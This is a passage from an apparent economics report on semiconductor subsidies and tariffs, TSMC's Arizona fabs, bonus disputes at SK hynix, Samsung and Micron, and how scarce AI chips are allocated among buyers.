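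Unlike an ordinary grant, which pays a company to build, the Intel deal gave the company cash with fewer conditions about building and made it more expensive to sell the factories. It also created a conflict of interest, because the government owns Intel shares and decides which of Intel's rivals pay tariffs or get export licences.

### Japan, Europe and China

Japan paid nearly half the cost of TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, which began volume production in late 2024. The fab makes older types of chips for customers such as Sony and the car-parts company Denso, so the subsidy matched the shortage of 2020 to 2023 more closely than most of the American spending did. Japan has also committed well over ¥1 trillion to Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Rapidus is a much riskier investment because it has no earlier generation of chips to learn from and no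 large customer base.

The European Union set a target of making 20% of the world's chips by 2030. The European Commission forecast a share of 11.7%, and in 2025 the EU's auditors said the target was very unlikely to be met. Germany had offered Intel about €10 billion for two fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled them in 2025. TSMC and three European partners are building a fab in Dresden with €5 billion of German aid. Like the first Kumamoto fab, it will make older types of chips.

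China has spent more over a longer period. ITIF cites an American government estimate of $150 billion over about ten years. It also reports that subsidies equalled just over 40% of SMIC's revenue from 2014 to 2018, compared with 3% or less for TSMC, Intel and Samsung. ITIF often argues for a tougher American policy towards China, but the company figures come from research by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

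Most of China's new capacity makes older chips. Analysts expected China's share of older-chip production to rise from 31% in 2023 to 39% in 2027. Subsidies can therefore build market share where a company can buy the machines it needs. They have been less effective at the leading edge, where China cannot buy EUV lithography machines and has to develop its own.

### Tariffs on Chinese electronics

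A subsidy lowers a domestic factory's costs, while a tariff raises the price of competing imports. The tariff affects only goods sold in the country that charges it, so it helps a company less with exports than a subsidy does.

In 2018 the Trump administration used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 to put new tariffs on Chinese goods. It charged 25% on chips from August and later added circuit boards and many computer parts, but not laptops or phones. President Biden kept the tariffs and doubled the rate on chips to 50% from January 2025.

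The tariffs did not cover most Chinese chips, because the chips entered the United States inside other products. But the tariffs did encourage companies to move final assembly out of China. In 2023 the economists Laura Alfaro and Davin Chor found that American imports had shifted towards Vietnam and Mexico, but that both countries had also increased their trade and investment ties with China. An American buyer could therefore stop importing from a Chinese factory and still depend on Chinese parts.

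### The chip tariff of 2026

The Information Technology Agreement had committed the United States to zero tariffs on chips. To get round this, the Trump administration used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Its proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced chips and products containing them from 15 January.

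The tariff covers accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. It exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups, public bodies, and consumer and industrial uses outside data centres. These exemptions leave very little covered, and the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

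The tariff on H200s does little to encourage companies to build fabs in the United States, but it makes sense as a charge on sales to China. The American constitution forbids taxes on exports. However, H200s bound for China had to pass through the United States, so the government could collect a tariff when they arrived.

The United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026, and importers paid the tariff on hardly any of them, as Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. A 25% duty on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

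The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department had to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July but had not published its findings by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In September, Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

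A 25% tariff on a $3 million rack of GPUs would add $750,000, raising the full cost of installing it by almost 17%. The owner could avoid the tariff by putting the rack in a data centre abroad and using it over the internet, so a tariff meant to bring chip factories home could lead companies to build their data centres in other countries.

Stan cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that removing the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The association also estimates that companies would cancel, delay or move about $450 billion of planned capacity. These numbers may be too high, because the association represents large technology companies that would pay the tariff. It is easier to believe that the tariff would do some harm, because American fabs could not replace the imports for years.

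ITIF estimated that a 25% tariff on all imported chips would reduce American economic growth by 0.24 percentage points in the first year. The tariff now in force exempts almost everything, so that estimate does not apply to it.

### The deal with Taiwan

On 15 January 2026, the day the chip tariff took effect, the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American chips, energy and AI, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). This included $100 billion that TSMC had promised in 2025. Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion of credit. In return, the United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, as MeriTalk reported.

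The deal also ties future chip tariffs to construction. While a Taiwanese company is building an American plant, it can import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity, according to Manufacturing Dive. Imports above the limit get a reduced rate.

If a company builds a plant that will make 200,000 wafers a year, it can import 500,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free during construction and 300,000 afterwards. The finished plant's 200,000 wafers make up the difference, so the company's American customers can still get 500,000. The rule is designed to replace imports with local production without reducing total supply. It also rewards a company for starting another plant as soon as it finishes one.

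These quotas will matter only if the United States taxes the chips that Taiwanese companies sell there. As long as data centres are exempt, TSMC's AI customers do not need the quotas. The threat of a wider tariff may still influence TSMC, because a fab takes years to build and the company has to decide before it knows what the government will do.

USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* bases the 15% general rate on the "reciprocal" tariffs that President Trump had introduced under an emergency law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that this law did not authorise tariffs. In November the government proposed new tariffs on several trading partners under Section 301, accusing them of excess production. The proposed tariffs do not cover chips and IT equipment, according to *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026).

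### AI servers move to Mexico and Texas

After 2018, Taiwanese contract manufacturers moved much of their server production for American customers from China to Taiwan, Mexico and Southeast Asia. Foxconn built a very large plant in Guadalajara, Mexico, for Nvidia's systems. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that Foxconn would also build its AI computers in Houston and that Wistron would build them in Fort Worth.

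Mexico is close to American data centres and has lower wages than Texas. It also benefits from the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in 2020. In 2025, goods that qualified under the agreement were exempt from the 25% tariff that President Trump put on other imports from Mexico.

To qualify, a product has to pass a rule of origin. A common test is whether work in North America has moved the imported parts into a different customs category. A server assembled there from imported processors and circuit boards can pass this test even if Asian chips account for nearly all its value. The rule therefore encourages companies to assemble servers in Mexico but gives them little reason to make the chips there.

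The new chip tariff could remove some of Mexico's advantage. The main text of the proclamation exempts products based on how the buyer will use them and has no exemption for North American goods. If the data-centre exemption ended, a server from Guadalajara might face the same duty as one from Taiwan, unless the government added an exception.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020, before the CHIPS Act, and has enlarged it several times. The table shows how many permanent jobs the company expected at different stages. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) gives the investment totals for 2020 and 2024, and 凤凰网科技's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026) gives the latest figures.

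| Date | Planned investment | Permanent jobs at TSMC | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | 1,600 | $7.5 million |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | 4,500 | $8.9 million |
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 6,000 | $10.8 million |
| December 2026 | $265 billion | 18,000 | $14.7 million |

The last row is uncertain because the 18,000 jobs may not include people already working there. EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026) separately projects more than 21,000 jobs after construction, or about $12.6 million each. By either figure, chip fabs are an expensive way to create permanent jobs. TSMC's first three Arizona fabs were to employ about as many people as Fairchild's Hong Kong operation did in 1967, and the federal grant alone came to $1.1 million for each job at those three fabs.

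Construction employs more people, but only temporarily. About 30,000 construction workers had worked on TSMC's Arizona project by December 2026, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026).

On 4 December President Trump said that the investment had grown to $365 billion. TSMC corrected this the same day. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, had mentioned $100 billion at the ceremony, but the company had already announced that money in July. The White House kept using the higher figure.

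### What the Arizona fabs make

The first fab has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 and now contributes to TSMC's profits, as Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC planned to start installing machines in the second fab in late 2026 and in the third in September 2027. The second should start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026). That is almost five years after TSMC began making them in Taiwan.

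Arizona still accounts for a small part of TSMC's capacity. TSMC originally planned for its first fab there to process 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, while the whole company could process about 17 million in 2024. This comparison understates Arizona's importance because many of the 17 million were for older, cheaper chips. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips. Plants announced since then could raise that share, but Taiwan would probably keep most of this capacity for years.

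Estimates of how much more it costs to make chips in America vary widely. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, said in 2022 that American chips cost 50% more to make. In 2025 TechInsights put the difference at less than 10% per wafer. It argued that machines, which cost about the same everywhere, account for most of the cost, while labour accounts for less than 2%. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, said that year that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more.

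TSMC's accounts suggest that the early costs are higher. The company expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years. Suppose it normally spends $35 to make chips that sell for $100, and foreign fabs bring in $10 of those sales. At Taiwanese costs, the foreign chips would cost $3.50 to make. A 3-point drop in the company's margin would mean they cost $6.50, or 86% more.

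TechInsights could still be right, because new fabs have high costs before they are full and TSMC's figure also includes its plants in Japan and Germany. TSMC also said in 2023 that fab buildings cost four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, partly because of labour, permits and safety rules. The gap in running costs could shrink as the Arizona fabs fill up, but TSMC will still have paid more to build them.

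Accelerators with processors made in Arizona still depend on Asia for packaging and memory. In 2025, Nvidia's first Blackwell wafers from TSMC's Arizona factory needed advanced packaging in Taiwan. TSMC plans packaging plants in Arizona, and the American company Amkor is building one nearby that should start production in 2028. Until these plants can handle large volumes, a blockade of Taiwan could stop production of accelerators that use Arizona-made processors. The high-bandwidth memory still comes mostly from South Korea, though SK hynix is building a packaging plant for it in Indiana.

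### The dispute over Taiwanese workers

In July 2023 TSMC delayed the first fab from 2024 to 2025, saying Arizona had too few people who knew how to install its equipment. It wanted to bring in about 500 more workers from Taiwan, but local building unions asked politicians to block their visas. The unions said American workers could do the job and accused TSMC of using a supposed shortage as an excuse to hire cheaper labour. They also complained about safety and poor management on the site.

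TSMC had a case for bringing in foreign specialists. Hardly anyone had built a leading-edge fab in the United States, so few Americans had recently installed the machines for one. But public money was supporting the project partly to create American jobs, so the unions could reasonably ask TSMC to train people. In December 2023 the company and the unions agreed to cooperate on training and safety. TSMC would hire locally but could also bring in foreign specialists.

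The construction unions had more influence over TSMC than most electronics workers had over their employers in earlier decades, because TSMC could not move a half-built fab, wanted federal money, and needed thousands of electricians and pipefitters. That influence will weaken once construction ends, because the agreement covered the builders and the permanent staff have no union.

In a lawsuit that began in 2024, current and former TSMC workers, including permanent employees, accused the company of favouring people from Taiwan in hiring and promotion and of holding meetings in Mandarin that others could not follow. TSMC denied discrimination. About half of its 2,200 Phoenix employees at the time had come from Taiwan, according to The New York Times. That alone does not prove the claim, since a new fab needs experienced people, but it shows how much the site still relied on Taiwan for skills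 as well as money.

### Which dependences have shrunk?

American buyers now depend less on China for server assembly. But much of the work went to other countries, and the same few Taiwanese companies still do most of it. A plant in Mexico or Texas is safer from a conflict in Asia only if it can still get chips, memory and circuit boards.

The supply of processors has started to depend less on Taiwan, though so far only for an older generation. It has not become less dependent on TSMC. If Arizona eventually has 30% of TSMC's newest capacity and Taiwan has the other 70%, the concentration index for that capacity will fall from 10,000 to 5,800 (70² + 30²) when measured by country but stay at 10,000 when measured by company.

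TSMC's fabs in Phoenix could keep running during a blockade of Taiwan, at least until they needed parts or engineering help from there. They would not protect Nvidia if TSMC raised its prices or put another customer first. The United States could also regulate them more directly than it can regulate plants in Taiwan.

Other dependencies have hardly changed. TSMC needs ASML's machines in Arizona just as it does in Taiwan, and a new fab does not replace Chinese gallium or rare earths. Intel could reduce the dependence on TSMC if it won large orders for AI chips. The American government now has a financial interest in helping Intel win them, but customers need to know that Intel can deliver enough working chips on time, which has been a bigger obstacle than money.

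## Memory-chip workers bargain over AI profits, 2024 to 2026

Most high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from fabs in South Korea. Fabs are hard to move, so their workers can bargain harder than computer assemblers could. Between 2024 and 2026, workers at all three major HBM suppliers demanded a larger and more predictable share of the profits from AI. Workers at SK hynix and Samsung won bonuses worth hundreds of thousands of dollars each. At Micron in Taiwan, one of the two unions still had no agreement in December 2026.

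### A weak strike at Samsung and a generous deal at SK hynix

Samsung Electronics had its first full strike in July 2024. Its chip business had lost money during a slump in memory prices, and the company paid no performance bonuses in 2024, according to *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants* (Gioino, 2026). The company's largest union at the time wanted a bigger pay rise and a clearer formula for bonuses. The union counted about 6,500 strikers at first, roughly 5% of Samsung's employees in South Korea. Samsung said production continued as normal, and the strikers returned to work in early August without a deal.

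SK hynix's workers won much more in negotiations the next year. The company had 62% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2025, and its profits were rising fast. That September it agreed to put 10% of its annual operating profit into staff bonuses for ten years and to remove the cap on each person's bonus.

In August 2026, SK hynix expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for the year and had about 35,000 employees, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*. The bonus would therefore be:

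250 trillion won × 10% = 25 trillion won

25 trillion won ÷ 35,000 = about 714 million won each

That is a little over $500,000, an average based on a forecast, so actual bonuses could differ. In February 2026, the bonuses had averaged about $95,000. The percentage had not changed, but expected profit had grown enough to make the expected average bonus more than five times as large.

### Samsung's workers threaten an 18-day strike

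Samsung's employees could see what SK hynix paid for similar work, and some left for SK hynix. Choi Seung-ho, who led Samsung's largest union in 2026, said about 200 had gone in four months. The union asked for 15% of operating profit, a 7% pay rise and an end to the cap on bonuses at 50% of base salary. Management offered about 13% of operating profit, but only as a one-time payment for 2026.

In April, union members walked out for a day. During the affected shift, foundry output reportedly fell by 58% and memory output by 18%. Figures from a single shift are a rough guide to a longer stoppage, but if memory output stayed 18% lower for 18 days, Samsung would lose about three days of memory production. Samsung feared much larger losses, because a fab that can run for a shift with few people may not run for weeks without maintenance and repairs.

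The union planned an 18-day strike from 21 May and expected nearly 45,000 people to take part. People in the industry estimated losses of 30 trillion to 100 trillion won, while the bank JPMorgan estimated that reduced production would cost a little over 4 trillion won in revenue. JPMorgan also calculated that meeting the union's demands in full would lower Samsung's 2026 operating profit by 7% to 12%. By the bank's estimates, accepting the demands could have cost Samsung more than the strike, although a strike might also have driven customers away for years.

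Samsung and the union reached a deal in May, and the strike did not go ahead. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*, gives the terms of Samsung's new special bonus: the company puts in 10.5% of its operating profit and pays the bonus in treasury shares, which are its own shares that it already holds. As a formula:

bonus pool = 0.105 × operating profit

Every 100 trillion won of profit adds 10.5 trillion won to the bonus pool, compared with 15 trillion under the union's original demand. AFP reported that about 60% of Samsung's workforce in South Korea could receive the bonus, which would be roughly $370,000 each in 2026 if profits matched market estimates. The 10.5% share was lower than management's one-time offer, but the union had wanted a lasting formula as well as a large payment.

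The settlement led workers at South Korean biotech, car and shipbuilding companies to ask for a larger share of profits. In Taiwan, TSMC staff were also unhappy about their bonuses. The chief executive, C.C. Wei, held a meeting to explain them to employees, and the company said bonuses would grow by more than 30% that year.

### SK hynix's staff vote on payment in shares

In August 2026, SK hynix and its union negotiators agreed on a 6.3% pay rise and a new bonus split of 60% treasury shares and 40% cash. Employees could still take up to 80% of their 2026 bonus in cash. Under the normal split, an average bonus of 714 million won would include about 429 million won in shares.

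Some members objected that the company was changing a ten-year agreement after only one year. Shares would also make their income depend more on the memory market, because a slump that reduced the bonus would probably lower the share price too. On 25 August the two production workers' unions rejected the deal by 25 votes, 7,535 to 7,510.

Three weeks later, the unions approved a split of half cash and half shares, with 57.08% in favour. The scheme is to last until 2034, and the company may defer up to 3% of wages in a loss-making year (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*). Employees can choose to take from 50% to 100% in shares, in steps of 10% (황, 2026, iNews24). The rejection moved about 71 million won of an average bonus from shares to cash under the normal split. It did not restore the all-cash payments that staff had expected, and some employees formed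 a new union in protest.

### Micron's dispute in Taiwan

Micron employs about 15,000 people in Taiwan, where it makes both ordinary DRAM and HBM, according to Reuters' *Micron union in Taiwan to launch strike as bonus dispute escalates* (2026). One union represents workers in Taichung, where Micron has more than 10,000 employees, and another represents those in Taoyuan, where it has nearly 3,000.

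In September 2026 Micron offered bonuses of up to 68 months' pay, or NT$3.4 million (about $104,000) for someone earning NT$50,000 a month. Workers asked for 83 months' pay and 15% of operating profit, paid every quarter (The Straits Times, *Micron's Taiwan workers threaten strike*, 2026). They objected both to the size of the offer and to its being a one-time reward, which would leave Micron free to decide what to pay the next year. A fixed percentage would let employees work out what the company owed them (Focus Taiwan, *Micron Taiwan union rejects one-time reward package*, 2026).

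Members of Micron's Taoyuan union approved a strike, according to AsiaOne's *Micron's Taoyuan union in Taiwan secures authorisation to strike* (2026), and the union called one for 22 October to support the Taichung union, which was due to meet Micron that day. But the Taichung union signed a deal on 21 October, according to AsiaOne's *Micron, Taiwan union sign deal, withdraw from mediation* (2026). Lin Che-jui, the Taoyuan union's chair, said Micron would not show the Taoyuan negotiators its plan unless they signed a confidentiality agreement and called off the strike, which they refused to do.

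Only 11 people, all union officers acting as representatives, took part in the 24-hour strike, Lin told 李 (2026) in *美光罷工2》四大訴求遭台中先「偷跑」 桃園工會還原經過：聯繫不到台中幹部*. The union had first hoped every member would join but changed its plan after Micron promised its best package ever. Larger figures in accounts of the dispute count voters, including the 1,637 who, according to the union's statement afterwards, voted during the strike.

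| Date in 2026 | What members did | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October (result) | Voted to authorise a strike | 1,994 |
| 22–23 October | Stopped work | 11 |
| 22–23 October | Voted on Micron's plan | 1,637, of whom 1,633 were against |
| 21–24 November | Voted on Micron's plan again | 1,852, of whom 1,567 were against |

The union called its action the first strike in Taiwan's chip industry. It was more a warning than an attempt to stop production, and we can learn little from it about what a full strike would do.

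Micron's October plan kept the existing bonus and added a quarterly one, half in cash and half in shares. The company did not say what percentage of its annual revenue would go into the bonus pool, according to 李 (2026), in *美光罷工3》台中工會批桃園罷工「殺雞取卵」 桃園員工不滿情緒發言、新機制仍有黑箱空間*. At talks on 27 October, the Taoyuan union asked Micron to apply the formula to its published accounts. Micron said that American securities law prevented it from disclosing important financial figures this way. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site, reported that the union's lawyer asked which provision Micron meant, and its representatives could not name one. Some members of the Taichung union were also unhappy and began a petition to withdraw its authority, according to 陳 (2026), in *美光桃園工會：近7成全體會員反對方案 勞資協商仍陷僵局*.

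In early November Bloomberg reported that Micron had almost completely stopped work on a new fab in Taoyuan, which was to cost between $3 billion and $4.5 billion and open in 2028. Its sources said that executives were worried about the dispute. Micron said its operations in Taiwan were normal but did not directly address the new fab. 姚 (2026) reports in *外媒傳美光因勞資糾紛暫緩45億美元擴廠計畫 桃園工會：非官方消息* that the union suspected somebody had leaked the story to put pressure on its members. Relocation still matters to workers at a fab because Micron can build its next one in another country, even though it cannot easily move a working one.

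On 12 November the union conceded in an open letter that its campaign had failed, and told members they could accept individual agreements if the pressure was too great. It said prosecutors had questioned members after Micron accused some of leaking information, and that its secretary-general had paid NT$100,000 in bail. Taoyuan's city government then persuaded the two sides to return for mediation.

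The remaining disagreement was partly about a "peace clause", which would limit the union's right to take industrial action while the agreement lasted. Members rejected Micron's version again in November. Opposition was still strong but no longer almost unanimous, with 282 votes in favour compared with at most four in October (李, 2026, *美光桃園1117調解方案投票「八成反對」 工會籲明提合理方案對等協商*).

At another meeting on 4 December, the union dropped its demand for higher payments and instead asked for clear rules and a different peace clause. *美光勞資爭議3度協調 工會修正10點內容* (詹, 2026) reports that the union also accused Micron of pressing staff to leave the union, which the company denied. The meeting ended without a deal. Micron estimated that its package would raise total pay to nearly 2.7 times its previous level for more than 80% of staff, with production workers earning over NT$2 million a year (about $61,000) and senior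 engineers up to NT$6 million. Micron asked for an answer by 7 December, according to 三立新聞網's *美光桃園勞資調解未果！美光端出「8+2年」承諾 盼12/7前獲工會回應* (2026).

### Why memory workers have leverage

The economist Alfred Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) when a small group of workers can push up its pay without losing many jobs. One of his examples was plasterers, who do a small but necessary part of the work on a house. Four conditions help such a group: customers keep buying the product when its price rises, the employer cannot easily replace the workers, their wages are a small share of total cost, and suppliers of other inputs must accept lower returns because they cannot easily take those inputs elsewhere.

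A simple version of the theory, which John Hicks later developed, puts the first three conditions into one formula:

e = (1 − s)σ + sη

Here *e* is the percentage fall in employment when wages rise by 1%, and *s* is the share of wages in total cost. The term σ measures how easily the employer can replace workers with machines or other inputs, and η is the percentage fall in sales when the product's price rises by 1%.

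If wages are 10% of costs, σ is 0.2 and η is 0.5, then *e* is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.23, and a 10% pay rise would eliminate about 2.3% of the jobs. If the employer could replace workers much more easily, with σ at 1.5, the same rise would eliminate 14%. Hicks pointed out that a small share of costs helps workers only when η is larger than σ, meaning that customers can do without the product more easily than employers can replace workers.

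Memory workers meet these conditions unusually well. Data-centre companies cannot use their accelerators without HBM, and only three major suppliers make it. Gioino recounts a Korean report that Samsung planned to ask Apple for a 60% increase in the price of phone memory but opened by demanding 100%, which Apple accepted at once. This is only one story, and it concerns ordinary memory, but it suggests that buyers were more worried about running short than about the price.

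Training engineers to keep a particular process working takes time, and most experienced ones already work for one of the three companies. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told AFP that chip engineers in Taiwan and South Korea had "immense" leverage. The departures from Samsung to SK hynix support his claim, because they show that a rival wanted the same people.

Ordinary wages are also small compared with profits. If SK hynix's 35,000 employees earned an average of 120 million won before bonuses, their pay would total 4.2 trillion won, less than 2% of the company's expected profit. The bonuses are much larger, but they come out of profit and do not raise the cost of producing another chip.

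Marshall's last condition concerns the suppliers of the other inputs, including the shareholders who paid for the fabs. Shareholders cannot move the buildings and machines elsewhere when workers ask for more, so workers can win part of the shareholders' profit. Rivals also cannot quickly build new fabs to fill the gap. The condition is weaker for future investment, as Micron's workers in Taoyuan may have found.

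The formula was designed for wages, and a profit share works somewhat differently because the size of SK hynix's pool does not depend on how many people share it. If the company hired another 1,000 people with the same profit, the average bonus would fall from 714 million won to about 694 million. Existing employees therefore have a reason to dislike hiring, although the scheme gives the company no extra reason to cut jobs.

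A strike threat adds to this leverage because stopping a fab can ruin the wafers inside it. Each wafer takes several months to make, and Gioino values it at $20,000. At that price, scrapping 50,000 unfinished wafers would cost a company $1 billion. Samsung therefore put fewer wafers into production before the planned May strike, so the threat alone reduced future output.

Makers also had little chance to make up lost production after a strike. Samsung had already sold all the HBM4 it would make in 2026, and the wider memory shortage left few spare production lines. At an annual profit of 250 trillion won, SK hynix would earn about 0.68 trillion won a day. Raising its bonus pool from 10% of profit to 11% would cost 2.5 trillion won, or less than four days' profit, so management could rationally concede a great deal to avoid a long strike.

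The calculation overstates the cost of a short strike if a fab keeps running with few people, as Samsung's memory lines largely did in April. A cut in supply would also raise memory prices further. Samsung would recover some of its losses this way, but SK hynix and Micron would get the higher prices without losing any production.

### Who was left out

Samsung's new bonus divided its workforce. Those who qualify are mainly in the chip business, while employees who make phones, televisions and appliances get far less. The memory boom can even hurt the device business by raising the price it pays for chips. Device employees could reasonably feel that they were paying for someone else's bonus, but they had no comparable chokepoint to use in negotiations.

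This division weakened the union as well. Under South Korean labour law, an employer generally needs the consent of a union that represents most of its workforce before changing work rules to employees' disadvantage. Samsung's largest union had a majority in 2026 but later lost it. It can still negotiate, but it has less claim to speak for all employees.

The state also limited how far the dispute could go. At a 17-hour session on 13 May, the National Labor Relations Commission proposed bonuses totalling about 40 trillion won, which the union rejected. South Korea's labour minister can suspend a strike for 30 days if it threatens the national economy. This is a particular problem for a union at a chokepoint, because the more damage its strike could do, the stronger the government's case for stopping it.

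Subcontracted workers did not share in these deals, although fabs depend on them for cleaning, maintenance and the supply of chemicals and gases. Since March 2026, South Korean law has made it easier for them to bargain with a company that effectively controls their working conditions. This may help them win better pay, but they are usually easier to replace than process engineers. Migrant workers in Taiwan's chip plants are in an even weaker position, because debt and visa rules make it hard for them to leave.

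Even the employees who won large bonuses depend on a market that has often collapsed. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and a bonus pool set at 10% of operating profit would be zero in such a year. If its profit fell from 250 trillion won to 50 trillion, the average bonus for 35,000 people would fall from 714 million won to 143 million. A permanent percentage prevents management from reducing the workers' share in good years, but it does not protect their income in bad ones. Putting more of the gain into basic pay would have been safer for workers, though companies would have resisted because wages are harder to cut in a slump.

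### Should everyone in South Korea get a share?

On 12 May, while Samsung and its union were still negotiating, the presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom proposed paying South Koreans a "citizen dividend" from the AI boom. Kim argued that the whole country had spent half a century building the industrial base behind the profits. The proposal was compared to Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend.

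Investors first thought the idea was a new tax on Samsung and SK hynix. South Korea's main share index fell by as much as 5.1% that day, wiping out more than $300 billion. Kim then explained that the money would come from the extra tax revenue the boom was already producing, and the president's office said this was a personal view rather than government policy. The index closed at a record high the next day, so the fall is better evidence of the initial confusion than of whether a dividend would harm the companies.

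The two companies' corporate tax for 2026 could exceed 100 trillion won, according to Gioino. If the government paid out a fifth of that, 20 trillion won, as a dividend to about 52 million people, each would receive roughly 385,000 won, or less than $300. The average SK hynix bonus would be more than 1,800 times as large.

Kim's argument has some historical basis, because the state helped chipmakers with finance, research and protection in their early years. A cleaner, teacher or subcontractor who paid taxes through those decades contributed to that support and gets nothing from a company bonus. But the comparison with Alaska is imperfect, because Alaska owns the oil under state land, while private shareholders own Samsung and SK hynix and bore many of their losses. Alaska also saves part of its oil income and pays residents from a diversified fund, which makes the payments steadier. If South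 Korea paid out each year's chip taxes directly, the dividend would shrink whenever memory prices fell.

The dividend would also compete with other uses for the money, such as pensions, training or paying down debt. A fund that saved the extra revenue from good years would suit such an unpredictable industry better than an immediate payment. It would let voters decide who benefits, rather than whichever workers can stop production.

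Some shareholders sued SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, arguing that the company should not pay bonuses linked to operating profit without shareholder approval. Shah told AFP that shareholders were gaining the most from the boom overall, followed by senior executives, employees with stock options, and then chip engineers.

### A share of the profits without a say over the chips

The unions' main demands were about how much companies pay and how they calculate it. None of the settlements gave workers a role in choosing customers, setting prices, deciding which orders to fill first or restricting what buyers do with AI. A full strike at Samsung could have delayed memory deliveries to data centres, but management would still have decided which customers waited longest.

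Micron's Taoyuan union came closest to asking for influence over the company. It called for "democracy within the industry" and a transparent profit-sharing system, according to 姚 (2026), in *美光桃園工會宣布10月22日罷工一天 促資方回應分潤訴求*. Its questions went beyond pay because the new bonus formula depended partly on Micron's forecast of its own capital spending. Checking that forecast would tell the union something about how many chips Micron planned to make. But the union wanted the information to stop Micron from manipulating the bonus, and it did not ask to decide how much the company invested.

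Workers in other parts of the AI industry have tried to influence how customers use their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Memory workers would find this harder because the same HBM can go into an accelerator for a hospital or an army, and they may not know where it will end up. Their unions would also need a legal basis for striking over who buys the chips rather than over working conditions.

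Profit sharing gives employees a reason not to urge their company to refuse a customer. If SK hynix turned away a customer who would have brought in 1 trillion won of profit, and could not sell the chips to anyone else, the bonus pool would shrink by 100 billion won, or about 2.9 million won (roughly $2,000) per employee.

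## Who gets scarce AI chips, 2022 to 2026

Memory-chip workers bargained over profits and left the choice of customers to management. That choice has mattered more since late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off a surge in demand for AI accelerators that chipmakers have still not met. The largest cloud companies' orders affect the supply left for AI developers, phone makers, smaller companies and most governments.

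### How buyers reserve chips

An accelerator can't be finished without an advanced processor, high-bandwidth memory and a place on a packaging line, so Nvidia reserves all three long before it sells the product. Shilov's (2026) *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts the company's commitments at $390 billion in November, more than three times its revenue for the quarter. Its memory commitments alone had reached $160 billion in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

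Suppose TSMC can package a million accelerators next year and its regular customers have reserved 900,000. A newcomer with $10 billion could afford 250,000 at $40,000 each, but only 100,000 are left, and other latecomers want those too.

Suppliers like these reservations because an idle factory costs nearly as much as a busy one. A buyer that has committed to buy the output, or prepaid for some of it, shares the loss if demand falls. Prepayment favours companies that have cash or can borrow cheaply, even when a smaller buyer would use the chips just as well. Some companies pass the cost on. Oracle told investors in October 2026 that it planned to use customer prepayments and supplier financing to reduce its upfront spending on projects.

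### Nvidia chooses among its customers

Nvidia has not raised prices enough to end the queue for its chips, so it has to decide who waits. In February 2024 Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. This is sensible because it keeps chips from sitting unused, but it favours companies that have already secured buildings and electricity.

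Nvidia also has a commercial reason to sell its chips to a range of buyers, because hyperscalers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, while "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out accelerators, are not. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) divides Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI developers and neoclouds. Nvidia invested in CoreWeave in 2023 and agreed in 2025 to pay for capacity that CoreWeave could not rent to anyone else.

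Tunguz, a venture capitalist, argues that Nvidia is now undermining this strategy by tightening its financing terms for neoclouds. The share of revenue from neoclouds and developers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter, but that drop is too small to prove this.

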